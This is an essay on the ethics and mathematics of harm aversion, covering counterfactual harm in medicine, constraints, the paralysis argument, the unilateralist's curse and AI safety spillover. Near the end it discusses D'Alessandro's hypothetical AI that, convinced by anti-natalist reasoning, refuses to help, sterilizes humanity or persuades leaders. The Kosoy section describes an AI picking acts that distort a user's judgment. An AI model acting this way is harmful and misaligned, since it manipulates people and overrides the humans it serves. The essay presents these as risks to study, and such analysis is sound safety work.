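The 10% figure for treatment 2 assumes that allergic patients are as likely as anyone else to be robust. The treatment would kill nobody who would otherwise have lived if all the allergic patients were frail, but it would kill 20% of all patients if they were all robust. Either way, the survival rates would be 50% without the treatment and 80% with it. From the survival rates alone, we could conclude only that the harm from treatment 1 is also between 0 and 20%. We know that treatment 1 is harmless only because we are told that it does nothing when it fails.

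Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, point out that even an ideal randomized trial shows only how each group fares on average. Counterfactual harm depends on how the same patient would have fared under each option, which nobody observes. The exceptions are cases where the outcome of one option is certain. If everyone dies without treatment, for instance, no treatment can kill a person who would have lived. Data from outside trials can narrow the range of possible harm rates, but seldom to a single number. Sarvet and Stensrud add that patients will almost never learn how they would have fared under the other option, so nobody can check from the results whether a harm-averse policy achieved its aim.

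Ben-Michael, Imai and Jiang (2022), in *Policy Learning with Asymmetric Counterfactual Utilities*, show exactly where the difficulty enters. They call a utility asymmetric when the loss from a harmful treatment is larger than the gain from a useful one, which is how they read the Hippocratic principle. For a group of similar patients, the value of treating them is

gτ − (l − g)e − c

where g is the value of saving a patient, l is the loss from killing one, and c is the cost of the treatment. The change in the survival rate is τ, which a trial can measure. The share of patients who die only if treated is e, which a trial cannot measure. If g and l are equal, the term containing e vanishes and the trial is enough. If g is 1, l is 1 + λ and the treatment is free, the expression becomes τ − λe, which is the harm penalty of Richens and colleagues again. The information is missing only for someone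 who wants to give harm extra weight.

Ben-Michael and colleagues suggest choosing the policy with the smallest worst-case loss relative to some other policy. This gives a definite answer, but one that depends on which policy is used for comparison. Suppose λ is 2 and a doctor knows only the survival rates for treatment 2, so the value of treating is between −0.1 and 0.3. Treating could lose 0.1 compared with never treating, so by that comparison the safest choice is to withhold the drug, but withholding it could lose 0.3 compared with always treating, which makes giving it the safest choice. When they applied the method to right heart catheterization, an invasive diagnostic test, the recommendations varied substantially with choices of this kind.

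Richens and colleagues propose assuming the highest level of harm that the data allow, which guarantees that the decision-maker never accepts more harm per unit of benefit than λ permits. But this works badly in their own example. The highest possible harm there is the share of patients who die after treatment, which is 20% for treatments 1 and 2 and 22% for the harmless treatment with 78% survival. A doctor who penalizes those figures ranks the harmless treatment last at every value of λ. With this assumption, the do-no-harm rule again ranks treatments by survival, unless the doctor knows something about how they work.

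Richens and colleagues use the same gap in the data to argue for their approach. They call an act strictly harmful if some other act has at least as much expected utility and less expected harm. Two situations can have identical outcome statistics but different amounts of harm. An AI system whose objective depends only on acts and outcomes will choose the same way in both, and in one of them its choice can be strictly harmful. They prove that, under mild assumptions about what the user wants, every such objective leads to a strictly harmful choice after some change in circumstances. The harm penalty never does, provided the system has a correct model of causes and effects. So outcome statistics miss a real difference, and a decision-maker needs causal knowledge to act on it. A doctor may have that knowledge about an allergic reaction, but it is much harder to get for the effects of a new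 AI system on a whole society.

### The price in lives

Sarvet and Stensrud write that if policymakers maximize a counterfactual utility, "in general, more people will die". A policy chosen to maximize survival alone saves at least as many people as one chosen for any other goal, and often more. With the harmless treatment, which has 78% survival, 20 more patients per 1,000 die than with the alternative.

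A defender of the rule can answer that these deaths differ morally, because the doctor causes some of them and the disease causes the others. But the patients in the example don't know whether they are robust or allergic, so each faces a 20% chance of death with treatment 2 and 22% with the harmless treatment. A patient who simply wants to live would choose treatment 2, and a doctor who refused to give it would be protecting patients from a risk they all had good reason to take.

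The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Jonas Mikhaeil illustrate the objection with a game of Russian roulette. A player must choose between a gun that kills with probability 1/6 and one that kills with probability 1/7. Suppose the two guns' outcomes are independent, and a life saved by choosing the safer gun counts half as much as a life saved by choosing the other. The safer gun saves a player whom the other would have killed with probability 1/6 × 6/7 = 6/42. The more dangerous gun saves a player whom the safer one would have killed with probability 5/6 × 1/7 = 5/42. Half of 6/42 is less than 5/42, so under this weighting the player should choose the more dangerous gun, which is absurd.

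Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, reply that extra reluctance to cause harm looks reasonable in another setting with the same numbers. A judge can release someone who is awaiting trial or demand cash bail, which may keep that person in jail. Suppose that 6/7 of people would avoid rearrest under bail and 5/6 would avoid it if released. Assuming independence again, bail prevents a rearrest for about 14% of people and causes one for about 12%. A judge who thinks the state should be especially reluctant to cause harm might sensibly choose release.

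This shows the weights can be reasonable in some settings, but the bail case is weaker than it looks. Jail is a burden on everyone who can't pay, whether or not it affects their chance of rearrest, and a judge could reach the same decision by counting that burden as an ordinary cost. Koch and colleagues note that an ordinary utility with a large enough cost on one option can also favor the more dangerous gun. The roulette case remains a good objection to applying a fixed λ everywhere, but it has less force when a person causes the harm and the victim has not agreed to the risk.

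### Three treatments in a circle

A different objection is that harm comparisons can be inconsistent. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm: A Counter-argument*, imagine a patient with latent tuberculosis, an infection that has not yet become active disease. They rank six outcomes from worst to best and give them utilities from 1 to 6:

1. Death within a year
2. Tuberculosis that resists strong antibiotics
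3. Tuberculosis that resists weak antibiotics
4. Latent tuberculosis
5. Cure with side effects
6. Cure without side effects

The patient has three options, and their expected utilities are equal:

| Option | Possible outcomes | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 1/6 chance of outcome 1, 5/6 chance of outcome 4 | 3.5 |
| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 chance of outcome 2, 1/2 chance of outcome 5 | 3.5 |
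| Weak antibiotics | 5/6 chance of outcome 3, 1/6 chance of outcome 6 | 3.5 |

Sawant and Stensrud compare the options in pairs and ask what share of patients would do better with one than with the other. Trial data give only a range for each share. Between 1/2 and 2/3 of patients would do better with strong antibiotics than with no treatment, and the range is the same for weak antibiotics over strong ones. But between 2/3 and 5/6 would do better with no treatment than with weak antibiotics. A doctor who always moved to an option that helped more patients than it harmed could go from no treatment to strong antibiotics, then to weak antibiotics, and back to no treatment.

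The circle arises because this way of comparing treatments counts how many people are worse off but ignores how much worse off they are, as Sawant and Stensrud acknowledge. A one-point loss, from latent tuberculosis to a strain that resists weak antibiotics, counts as much as a three-point loss, from a cure to a strain that resists strong antibiotics.

Their example therefore doesn't refute the harm penalty of Richens and colleagues, which does take account of size. If the baseline is always no treatment, each option gets a single score, so the doctor's preferences can't be circular. Even if the baseline moves to the latest treatment after every switch, a doctor with a λ of zero or more switches only when the expected benefit is greater than the expected harm. Each switch then raises expected utility, so the doctor can't return to an earlier treatment. In the tuberculosis case, a doctor with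 a positive λ would stay with whatever treatment was already standard, because all three options have the same expected utility and any change would harm someone. This is consistent, but it may favor current practice too much.

Koch and colleagues answer the charge more generally. In their framework, a preference covers both what happens and what would have happened under the other options. Taking no treatment when the alternative was strong antibiotics therefore differs from taking no treatment when the alternative was weak antibiotics. The three comparisons no longer involve the same three items, so they don't form a circle. Koch and colleagues prove that harm-weighted preferences over these fuller descriptions satisfy the standard axioms of rational choice, including the one that rules out circles.

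This supports the logic better than the practice, because a doctor still has to choose one of three treatments. Koch and colleagues show that the doctor can get a consistent ranking by scoring every option against the full list at once. The ranking of two treatments may then depend on the third, even if the doctor can no longer offer it. Some people will accept that, since what counts as harm depends on the alternatives anyway, while others will prefer a simpler measure for this reason.

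### What an average leaves out

Sarvet and Stensrud offer a simpler measure, which they call interventionist harm. A treatment does interventionist harm if it lowers average expected welfare, compared with the baseline, among patients who share the same known and relevant characteristics. It doesn't matter which of those patients lose. A randomized trial can measure this harm directly. The measure also can't rank options in a circle, because each option has one expected utility.

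The ranking depends on the utilities assigned to the outcomes. When Sawant and Stensrud score the six tuberculosis outcomes as 0, 3, 4, 5, 9 and 10, strong antibiotics come first, weak ones second and no treatment last. With scores of 0, 1, 5, 8, 9 and 10, the order reverses. Any measure that considers the size of a harm needs such numbers, so this weakness is not specific to their definition.

The more serious problem is that the definition ignores harm to individuals if the group does no worse on average. Treatment 1 and treatment 2 both raise survival from 50% to 80%, so neither does interventionist harm, even though treatment 2 kills one patient in ten who would have lived. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) raises the same problem for AI systems that learn by trial and error. An action that is better on average can still leave a large share of people worse off than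 another action would have. A rule against interventionist harm requires only that a group do no worse on average than under the baseline. It gives no extra weight to harm when comparing acts that pass this test, so it amounts to cost-benefit reasoning with a minimum standard.

Sarvet and Stensrud argue that their definition fits medical ethics better, because doctors meet the standard of due care if they choose a treatment that trials have found as good as the alternative. Some of their patients would have done better with the other treatment, but nobody accuses the doctors of violating non-maleficence. This is a good argument about when to blame a doctor, but it doesn't explain why doctors would prefer treatment 1 to treatment 2 before either has hurt anyone.

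The two definitions differ less in what they count as harm as doctors learn more about their patients. If a blood test could identify allergic patients, doctors could consider them as a separate group, whose average survival would fall from 50% to zero with treatment 2. Giving them that treatment would then count as interventionist harm as well. The definitions differ most when nobody can tell beforehand who will be made worse off, as is often the case when a company is about to release an AI model.

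### A "Hippocratic principle" for AI systems

Some researchers have applied these ideas to AI systems themselves. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) uses the counterfactual definition of harm and shows that an observer can estimate, within limits, from an AI system's behaviour how much harm the system expects its decisions to cause. The AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy has proposed the Hippocratic principle, which requires that an AI system not act in ways that, judged by the user's own beliefs, are expected to leave things worse than if the user handled the task alone.

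The baseline is the user acting without help. In Kosoy's setting, the system and the user share one set of controls, which the system can hand back at any time. A system that always handed them back would satisfy the principle but be useless. Kosoy therefore sketched a system that takes over for short periods while the user keeps reporting the chances of success. It chooses among actions the user might plausibly have taken, favoring those that lead to better reports.

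One danger is that the system might choose an act that distorts the user's judgment, so that the reports improve while the user's real prospects get worse. If the user would do such a thing 1% of the time, and the system picks from the most promising fifth of the user's likely acts, the chance of a distorting act could rise to at most 5%. Kosoy accepts a small increase like this if the system's other choices improve the user's prospects enough to outweigh it. Kosoy presented the method as evidence that the principle is achievable, and later revised the method.

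In the medical example, the principle sets a minimum expected value but does not ban harm. Suppose the user would leave the patient untreated, with a 50% chance of survival, and the AI system instead gives treatment 2, which raises the chance to 80%. The system satisfies the principle, even though one patient in ten dies who would have lived without treatment. An absolute do-no-harm rule would forbid the treatment, as would a weighted rule with a λ above 3.

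Kosoy's mathematical version is stricter than the version in words. It considers many possible "universes", or hypotheses about how the world works and what the user values, and requires that

average over universes of max(0, V(user) − V(AI)) ≤ ε

V(user) is the expected value if the user acts alone in a given universe, V(AI) is the expected value if the system acts, and ε is a small tolerance. Gains in one universe can't make up for losses in another. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a new drug raises survival from 50% to 90%, and a 10% chance that it is a poison that kills everyone. Average survival is 81% with the drug, compared with 50% without it. But the poison universe contributes a shortfall of 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, so the system must not give the drug if ε is less than 0.05.

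Whether treatment 2 passes the test then depends on what counts as a separate universe. If a patient's allergy is a matter of chance within one universe, the treatment passes. If each universe specifies whether the patient is allergic and whether the patient is robust, the shortfall is 0.1, equal to the expected counterfactual harm that Richens and colleagues calculate, and the treatment passes only if ε is at least 0.1.

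Both versions use the user's own values and baseline, so the principle protects other people only as far as the user cares about them. If someone is already planning a cyberattack, an AI system that helps them carry it out more effectively has not made things worse by their standards.

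## Arguments for and against putting the avoidance of harm first

The mathematics of harm aversion gives no reason to prefer one value of λ, the weight placed on harm, over another. One reason to choose a high value is that the people harmed by an action are often not the people who benefit from it.

### Harming some people for the benefit of others

A constraint is a moral limit on what one may do to others even when crossing it would produce more good. Philosophers call theories with such limits deontological. The argument for constraints runs roughly as follows:

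1. People lead separate lives, so a gain to one person doesn't make up for a loss to another.
2. Anyone who harms or endangers a person without consent, for other people's benefit, uses that person as a resource for the others.
3. A better total result is not enough to justify using someone in this way.
4. So the duty not to harm people comes before the aim of benefiting others.

*The paralysis argument* (MacAskill and Mogensen, 2019) discusses a case of Philippa Foot's that fits this conclusion. A driver is hurrying to the beach to save five people from the tide. The only path that is quick enough is narrow, and a walker on it can't get out of the way. Most people think the driver must not run the walker over. The philosopher Shelly Kagan noticed that the distinction between doing and allowing harm doesn't fully explain this, because a driver who carries on also actively benefits five people.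 To condemn the driver, we must add that the reasons against harming are stronger than the reasons for providing an equal benefit.

The encyclopedia article *Risk Ethics* points out that cost-benefit reasoning draws no moral distinction between taking a serious risk for one's own benefit and exposing someone else to the same risk for that benefit.

An absolute constraint against killing would forbid killing one person to save a million. According to *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence* (D'Alessandro, 2024), many deontologists now avoid this result by making the reasons against harming much stronger than the reasons for benefiting, but not infinitely stronger. Even then, if killing is so bad, it seems odd to forbid one killing that would prevent five others. The usual answer is that constraints are agent-relative, meaning they govern what each person does and don't require anyone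 to minimize the total number of killings.

*No-one can reasonably want others to successfully follow it*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, disputes that answer. Even if the driver has a special reason to avoid doing harm himself, the rest of us don't share it, so we should hope that he saves the five. A defender of the constraint can accept this, because hoping for an act doesn't make it permissible, just as a patient's hope that a surgeon will steal a kidney for him doesn't permit the surgeon to do so.

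The argument is good, but it supports a weaker principle than "first, do no harm". It doesn't apply to patients who accept a risky treatment for their own benefit, because nobody is using them to benefit someone else.

### Trusting one's own good intentions

People who don't think constraints have special moral weight may still want a rule that puts avoiding harm first, because they distrust their own judgment. According to First10EM, doctors tend to discount harms and talk up benefits. If well-meaning people in general share this bias, they may do better by following a fixed rule than by judging each case on its merits.

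In 1859, Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier, had a dozen or two rabbits shipped from England to Australia. He reportedly said that a few rabbits could do little harm and might provide a touch of home. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) tells this story and that of Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who realized in 1939 that uranium might make a bomb. Rotblat kept quiet until war broke out, then told colleagues because he feared a German bomb, which set off Britain's atomic bomb project. He later left the American project after deciding that he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated the chance that the United States would use the bomb offensively.

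*Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) gives a more recent example. When critics challenged experiments that gave flu viruses new abilities, the researchers relied on internal reviews, on reviewers with priorities close to their own, and on the general value of knowledge. *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* adds that experts often forget to count the chance that they are wrong, which may be the largest part of the risk for everyone else.

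These anecdotes don't measure how common the bias is. If we knew its size, we could correct it by giving harm extra weight. Suppose someone sees benefits as 50% larger than they are and harms as half their true size. They overstate the ratio of benefit to harm by a factor of three, so a λ of 2, which requires three units of benefit for each unit of harm, would cancel the error exactly. The same λ would make a well-calibrated person far too cautious.

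Austin's case suggests a more serious difficulty. He thought the harm would be close to zero, and tripling a number close to zero leaves it small. A biased person who applies a do-no-harm rule still has to estimate the harm, and the bias distorts that estimate. A specific prohibition, such as a ban on releasing foreign species, would have stopped him, and a review by people who didn't want to hunt rabbits might have. The argument from self-deception supports such measures better than it supports a general instruction to give harm more weight.

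### When anyone can act for everyone

Decisions made separately can lead to a bad result even if nobody is biased. Suppose that several laboratories have independently found a way to make a virus more dangerous. Publishing the method would help people who design defenses and people who design weapons, and on balance it would do harm. Each laboratory honestly estimates the effect and publishes only if it expects a good result. If even one wrongly expects a good result, it publishes the method, and the others' restraint makes no difference.

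Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. If each of N laboratories has a probability p of wrongly judging publication to be beneficial, the probability that at least one of them publishes is

1 − (1 − p)^N

Say that the true value of publishing is −1, and that each laboratory's estimate has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. Then p is about 16%, and the risk grows quickly with the number of laboratories:

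| Laboratories | Chance that at least one publishes |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16% |
| 2 | 29% |
| 5 | 58% |
| 10 | 82% |
| 20 | 97% |

The laboratory that publishes is the one with the most optimistic estimate, and the most optimistic of many estimates is usually too high. The same thing happens at auctions, where the winner tends to be the bidder who most overestimated the prize's value.

Bostrom and colleagues conclude that people in this position should become less willing to act alone, which they call the principle of conformity. Such people could share their evidence or vote. Among five laboratories, a majority vote cuts the chance of a wrong decision to publish from 58% to about 3%. Even an arbitrary rule, such as letting the tallest person decide, would bring it back to 16%. If people can't communicate, each can require a higher estimated benefit before acting. In one version of the model,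 where initiatives are as likely to be good as bad, the best threshold rises from zero for one agent to 0.54 for two and 1 for four.

Scientists have sometimes put the avoidance of harm first. In 1974, American microbiologists agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety, and the moratorium held until the Asilomar conference produced guidelines the next year.

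The principle of conformity can resemble a do-no-harm rule when it raises the threshold for acting, but the two have opposite effects when any one party can block a project. Suppose five laboratories must all agree before they can share a useful safety tool whose true value is +1. By the same arithmetic, there is a 58% chance that at least one of them wrongly thinks the tool is harmful and vetoes it. Following the principle of conformity makes each laboratory slower to object, while giving extra weight to harm would make it quicker.

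The strongest evidence against the principle is historical. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. The reply *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* emphasizes the original paper's concession that the principle might not have improved history. Bostrom and colleagues answer that we may remember mavericks' successes better than their failures. They add that earlier scholars were often too deferential for other reasons, so a bias toward acting alone partly corrected for that deference.

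Armstrong thinks institutions already control the curse in many fields. A chemist who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on, because later trials are meant to catch them. The curse matters most for new technologies, poorly regulated areas, and small chances of enormous harm. In 2016, Armstrong said future AI fell into all three categories.

### Harm that cannot be undone

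The case for caution is stronger when a mistake is permanent. It makes sense to wait if a harm can't be undone but a delay can, and if we would learn more about the danger by waiting.

Suppose that a new product has a 90% chance of doing 10 units of good and a 10% chance of doing 50 units of permanent harm. Releasing it at once has an expected value of 9 − 5 = 4. A year of testing would reveal whether the product is harmful but forgo 1 unit of benefit. If the developer tests first and releases only a safe product, the expected value is 9 − 1 = 8. Suppose instead that the developer could recall a bad product after only 5 units of harm. Releasing at once would then be worth 9 − 0.5 = 8.5, slightly more than testing. Waiting is better in the first case because the harm is permanent, and λ is zero in both cases.

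The precautionary principle is the legal counterpart of this argument. Aronson traces it to the German idea of *Vorsorge*, or foresight, which shaped rules on clean air in the 1960s and 1970s. In European food law, when an assessment has identified a possible harm to health but the science remains uncertain, the principle allows authorities to take provisional measures until they have better information.

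That version is modest, but the strongest version forbids any action unless we are certain that it will do no harm. This can rule out every option, because inaction may also do harm. Waiting can cause permanent harm too, as when people die while a regulator waits for more data. The argument for waiting also doesn't support a delay in which nobody learns anything. There is still a good reason to wait when the worst outcome is permanent and somebody will use the time to find out how likely it is. D'Alessandro applies this reasoning to AI, arguing that people can usually reverse a safety measure but could not reverse human extinction.

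### The victims of inaction

Critics of putting the avoidance of harm first argue that someone who dies for lack of a treatment that was held back out of caution loses as much as someone whom the treatment kills. If we ought to care equally about equal losses, we should give both deaths the same weight, which rules out any λ above zero.

Disease screening shows the difficulty of putting the avoidance of harm first. A screening program finds some dangerous illnesses early, but it also leads doctors to treat people whose condition would never have troubled them. *“First, do no harm”? Non-maleficence, population health and the ethics of risk* considers the objection that such programs are wrong even when they are effective, because they breach the duty not to inflict harm. Closing a program would satisfy the objection, but doctors would then find some people's illnesses too late.

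The best reply is that equal losses don't make two acts equally permissible. If they did, a surgeon would be allowed to kill one healthy person and use the organs to save three others. Almost everyone rejects this, including people who agree that three deaths are worse than one. The critic can answer that killing one person is much less clearly wrong if it would save billions.

So the argument refutes the idea that doing nothing is always blameless, and with it any absolute rule against doing harm, but it is compatible with giving harm a finite weight. It is strongest when nobody knows beforehand whom an action will hurt and whom it will save, as with the allergic patients.

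### Which risks are permissible

If people have a right not to be harmed, it seems they should also have a right not to be put at risk of harm. But a right against all risk would forbid driving, along with nearly everything else. In *Risk and Rights*, Steigleder observes that such a right would drastically restrict our freedom, although a theory of rights can't treat the risks we impose on others as unimportant. The philosopher Robert Nozick asked how small a probability of harm has to be before imposing it no longer violates someone's rights.

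The threshold for an acceptable probability of harm must depend on the size of the harm, although a fixed threshold would be simpler. Suppose that pressing a button brings a modest benefit but has a chance just below a fixed threshold of killing one person. MacAskill and Mogensen argue that if we learn it would kill a million people with the same probability, we obviously need to think again.

A threshold for acceptable risk may also have to depend on the reason for the risk. Critics of thresholds imagine a man who picks one revolver from an enormous pile, almost all of them unloaded, and fires it at a stranger for fun. He still seems to wrong the stranger, even if there are so many revolvers that the risk is smaller than that of many ordinary activities.

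Another approach lets people impose risks if they pay for any harm that results. Drivers' insurance works this way, but no payment can compensate someone who has died. *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* (2016) finds serious practical problems with both thresholds and compensation. It concludes that without a good account of the threshold, the problem of paralysis seems fatal to a right against risk.

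Sven Ove Hansson, a Swedish philosopher of risk, keeps the right not to be exposed to risk but allows exceptions. Other people may expose me to a risk if it is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to my advantage. Drivers endanger one another, for example, but we all gain from having roads. The man with the revolver offers the stranger nothing. Hansson's condition explains our ordinary judgments better than a threshold does, though deciding what is fair takes further argument. It could be hard for AI companies to meet, because their products may endanger people who never use them. A company would have to show that those people gain too, not only its customers.

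The paper on screening proposes a related rule, "ex-ante Do No Harm", which forbids policies that worsen any individual's prospects as judged beforehand (*ex ante*), when nobody knows who will suffer. A screening program could injure some people without breaking this rule, provided that it left nobody with worse prospects at the start.

### The paralysis argument

Driving also has effects that no insurer considers. MacAskill and Mogensen argue that these effects cause far more trouble for constraints than the risk of a crash does. Their argument has seven steps:

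1. Almost anything you do, such as driving to the shop for milk, slightly changes other people's timing. A difference of milliseconds can change which sperm fertilizes an egg, so over time your trip will change who is born.
2. Those people and their descendants will harm some people and benefit others. In the long run, these effects will be far larger than any you can foresee.
3. You have no more reason to expect benefits than harms among them.
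4. If you drive, you will have brought about the resulting harms. If you sit still, you will merely have allowed whatever harms occur.
5. The reasons against doing harm are stronger than the reasons against allowing it, and also stronger than the reasons for doing good.
6. So the unforeseeable effects count heavily against driving, and a carton of milk can't outweigh them.
7. The same goes for almost any other action, so you should do as little as possible.

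Car accidents illustrate the second step. An average American motorist has three or four accidents in a lifetime, and about three accidents in a thousand are fatal. We can therefore expect roughly one fatal crash for every hundred extra motorists born because of your trip. But your trip will also prevent other motorists from being born, which prevents the crashes they would have had.

Suppose the trip eventually causes a million deaths and prevents a million others. In cost-benefit reasoning these cancel out, so only the value of the milk matters. With a λ of 1, each death you cause counts twice, so the trip scores minus one million lives. A smaller λ helps very little, since even at 0.01 the score is minus 10,000.

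The fifth step needs support, because a defender of constraints might say that doing good is also better than merely letting good happen. The stronger reasons to do good could then balance the stronger reasons against doing harm. MacAskill and Mogensen reply with a case in which you have the only vial of a drug and can either give it to one patient yourself or let someone else use it to save five. You should clearly let the other person save the five, so the reasons to do good yourself don't have extra weight comparable to that of the reasons against doing harm.

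"The Paralysis Argument" treats the conclusion that people should sit still until they starve as absurd, and leaves defenders of constraints against doing harm to show which premise is false.

### Replies to the paralysis argument

The philosopher James Lenman argued in an earlier debate that effects nobody could foresee are irrelevant to whether an act is right. In reply, MacAskill and Mogensen give the example of a button that might kill a million people. They argue that we can't ignore an outcome just because its probability is low, and that there seems to be no other sensible way to separate foreseeable effects from unforeseeable ones.

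A person can do harm even when it reaches the victim through other people's free choices. An arms dealer who sells weapons to a murderous dictator shares in the killing, even if a competitor would otherwise have made the sale. A person can also do harm through a long and obscure chain of causes. If pressing the button on a magician's box kills a man in the front row, whoever presses it has killed him, even if the box contains a million unknown mechanisms.

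Sitting still might count as doing harm. If an earthquake throws you on top of someone and you stay there until they suffocate, you have done more than allow the death. MacAskill and Mogensen are therefore unsure whether their argument recommends staying completely still, but they think it would recommend something almost as bad.

Chappell (2021), in *The Paralysis of Deontology?*, considers a reply that David O'Brien suggested, which draws on the doctrine of double effect. The doctrine treats harm that one intends, or uses as a means, as harder to justify than harm that one merely foresees. Shoppers don't intend any distant deaths, so a constraint limited to intended harm would let them shop. But the driver on the way to the beach doesn't intend the walker's death either, so this constraint would no longer protect the walker. Chappell suspects that our intuitions about constraints mostly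 respond to how visible the victim is, which would be a poor basis for a moral principle.

*Deontology, the paralysis argument and altruistic longtermism*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, questions whether the harms of changing who is born outweigh the benefits. Most lives may contain far more good than bad, so the benefits could be greater even after we give the harms extra weight. The post also describes a driver who unknowingly cuts off a bank robber in traffic. The delay changes how the robbery unfolds a few minutes later, but the driver hasn't harmed its victims. Replacing one ordinary future person with another may be similar.

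The best reply seems to come from Unruh (2023), who argues in *The Constraint Against Doing Harm and Long-Term Consequences* that when an act raises nobody's risk of harm beforehand, the reason against doing harm is no stronger than the reason against allowing it. Your shopping trip will cause deaths, but for any particular person it is as likely to prevent an early death as to cause one. But if the driver carries on, the walker's risk rises to near certainty. This also answers Chappell, because the difference in risk is a reason to treat the walker differently whether or not anyone sees them.

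MacAskill and Mogensen object to replies of this kind with an example. A town considers buying an ambulance programmed to run over a pedestrian whenever this is necessary to save a larger number of patients on board. Everyone in the town is equally likely to be a pedestrian or a patient, so the purchase improves everyone's chances, yet it seems wrong. However, this case differs from a trip to buy milk, because the town knows that the ambulance will at some point single out a pedestrian and raise that person's risk enormously.

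Another of MacAskill and Mogensen's examples, a pair of enchanted dice, is harder for Unruh. A roll will either save a stranger or kill one, with roughly even chances, and the person who rolls gets a dollar. They think that anyone who accepts constraints against doing harm must refuse to roll. If the chances are exactly even for every person, Unruh's principle seems to allow rolling. This result is uncomfortable, but it is hard to name anyone who could object on their own behalf before the roll.

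MacAskill and Mogensen's preferred solution is to devote one's life to improving the very distant future, since benefits on that scale might justify the harms. According to the forum post, however, any act that makes a long future more likely also makes a long future full of suffering more likely, and a strong asymmetry would forbid taking that risk. Curran argues in *Longtermism and aggregation* that concern for the far future conflicts with skepticism about adding up benefits across people. The usual argument for constraints begins with a similar skepticism, so many of its supporters could not accept MacAskill and Mogensen's solution.

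### An AI system that puts harm first

A person convinced by the paralysis argument would probably carry on with everyday activities such as shopping, but D'Alessandro worries about an AI system that would act on such arguments. A system can follow a respectable moral theory and still be dangerous to humans. This is true even of deontology, which looks promising for machines because it is popular, has a well-developed logic and tells its followers not to harm people.

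The danger of putting the avoidance of harm first starts with an argument against having children. Every life contains pain and pleasure, and whoever creates a person helps to cause both. If a harmful act is permissible only when its benefits far outweigh its harms, and the benefits of an ordinary life do not, then creating people is wrong. Another version of the argument holds that creating people is wrong because nobody can consent beforehand to being born.

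A system that believed this might simply refuse to help, and its owners would then replace it. It would have no direct reason to kill people in order to stop them from having children, because constraints are agent-relative. D'Alessandro describes two ways in which it could become a threat anyway:

- **Preventing its own future wrongs.** The system might expect humans to use it to settle other galaxies and create vast numbers of people. Some philosophers think we may commit a smaller wrong now to keep ourselves from committing larger ones later. A system that agreed could decide to disable or sterilize the roughly 10 billion people alive in order to avoid helping to create 10²³ or more.
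- **Persuading people.** The system might want everyone to obey the rule, even if it would not use force. Argument seems permissible on any moral view, and a very persuasive system might need to convince only a few powerful leaders.

The first route needs an unusual reading of constraints, since most people who accept them would say the system may not sterilize anyone for the sake of its own record. The second assumes less, which makes it more worrying. Neither shows that a deontological system would probably behave like this, and D'Alessandro doesn't claim that it would. But humans who reach an appalling conclusion usually doubt the argument that led to it, and we can't count on a machine to do the same.

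Adding an absolute ban on dangerous acts doesn't easily solve the problem. The ban would again need a threshold of risk, and a threshold alone gives no guidance when every option exceeds it. A system forced to choose between a thousand deaths and human extinction needs a way to rank them. Theories that rule out adding up deaths also do badly here. One such theory settles conflicts between groups by a lottery weighted by group size. In a choice between losing everyone and losing half of humanity, that lottery would leave a one-in-three chance of extinction.

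D'Alessandro also considers a milder rule that gives a harm twice the weight of an equal benefit (λ = 1). Having children would then be permissible if a life's expected benefits were at least double its harms. D'Alessandro objects that the closer the two weights get, the more the theory looks like consequentialism, the view that only results matter. This is much less of a problem for engineers who want a safe system than for philosophers who want to preserve deontology.

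### Versions of the rule that survive

An absolute rule against causing harm fails because it would forbid surgery and, if it covered risks, driving. A weaker rule would give harms more weight than benefits. If it counts every harm an act leads to, however remote, it faces the paralysis argument: the extra weight could make the harms of almost any act outweigh its benefits, so we should do as little as possible. The rule avoids this problem only if the benefits of ordinary acts exceed the harms by a large enough margin, and nobody knows whether they do.

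A better, narrower rule is that we should not raise a person's overall risk of serious harm, without their consent and for other people's benefit, unless the stakes are very high. This rule protects the walker on the path but permits the trip for milk. It also permits treatment 2 from the medical example, since that treatment raises every patient's chance of survival. The rule must include a duty to investigate, because otherwise a company could keep everyone's estimated risk low by deliberately not finding out who was vulnerable. It also leaves open how high the stakes must be.

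The arguments from self-deception, the unilateralist's curse and irreversibility support three rules about how to decide: getting a review from people with no stake in the project, consulting the others who could take the same step, and waiting when a mistake would be permanent and waiting would bring better evidence. Someone who thinks a harm matters no more than an equal benefit has good reason to adopt all three, so they are easier to agree on than a constraint. They don't always favor caution, though. A laboratory that consulted the others might learn that its veto was the mistake.

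## How AI safety research can add to the danger

AI safety research aims to prevent harm, but even some of its supporters are unsure that it does. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, calls it a great cause but thinks the odds that such work turns out well are worse than 51 to 49. Karnofsky says that the more considerations one learns about, the closer the odds come to "50+ε%", or barely better than even.

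Safety research can do harm by making AI systems more capable, by giving false assurance, by drawing people and money into AI, or by provoking a political backlash. A safety result has "spillover" when it also makes AI systems more capable or gets them into use sooner. For example, a method for reading a model's inner workings may help one researcher detect deception and another find out why the model is bad at mathematics. Many safety researchers consider spillover harmful because faster progress leaves less time to learn how to control the systems.

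### Training from human feedback

The most disputed case of spillover is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Paul Christiano and others developed this training method at OpenAI starting in 2017, partly as a step toward supervising AI systems on tasks that people can't easily judge.

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a very large amount of text. This makes it fluent, but it may continue a question with more questions instead of answering. In RLHF, people compare pairs of its answers and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score r that predicts these choices:

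P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

An answer that scores two points higher than another should win about 88% of comparisons. The developer then trains the language model to produce answers with high scores, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

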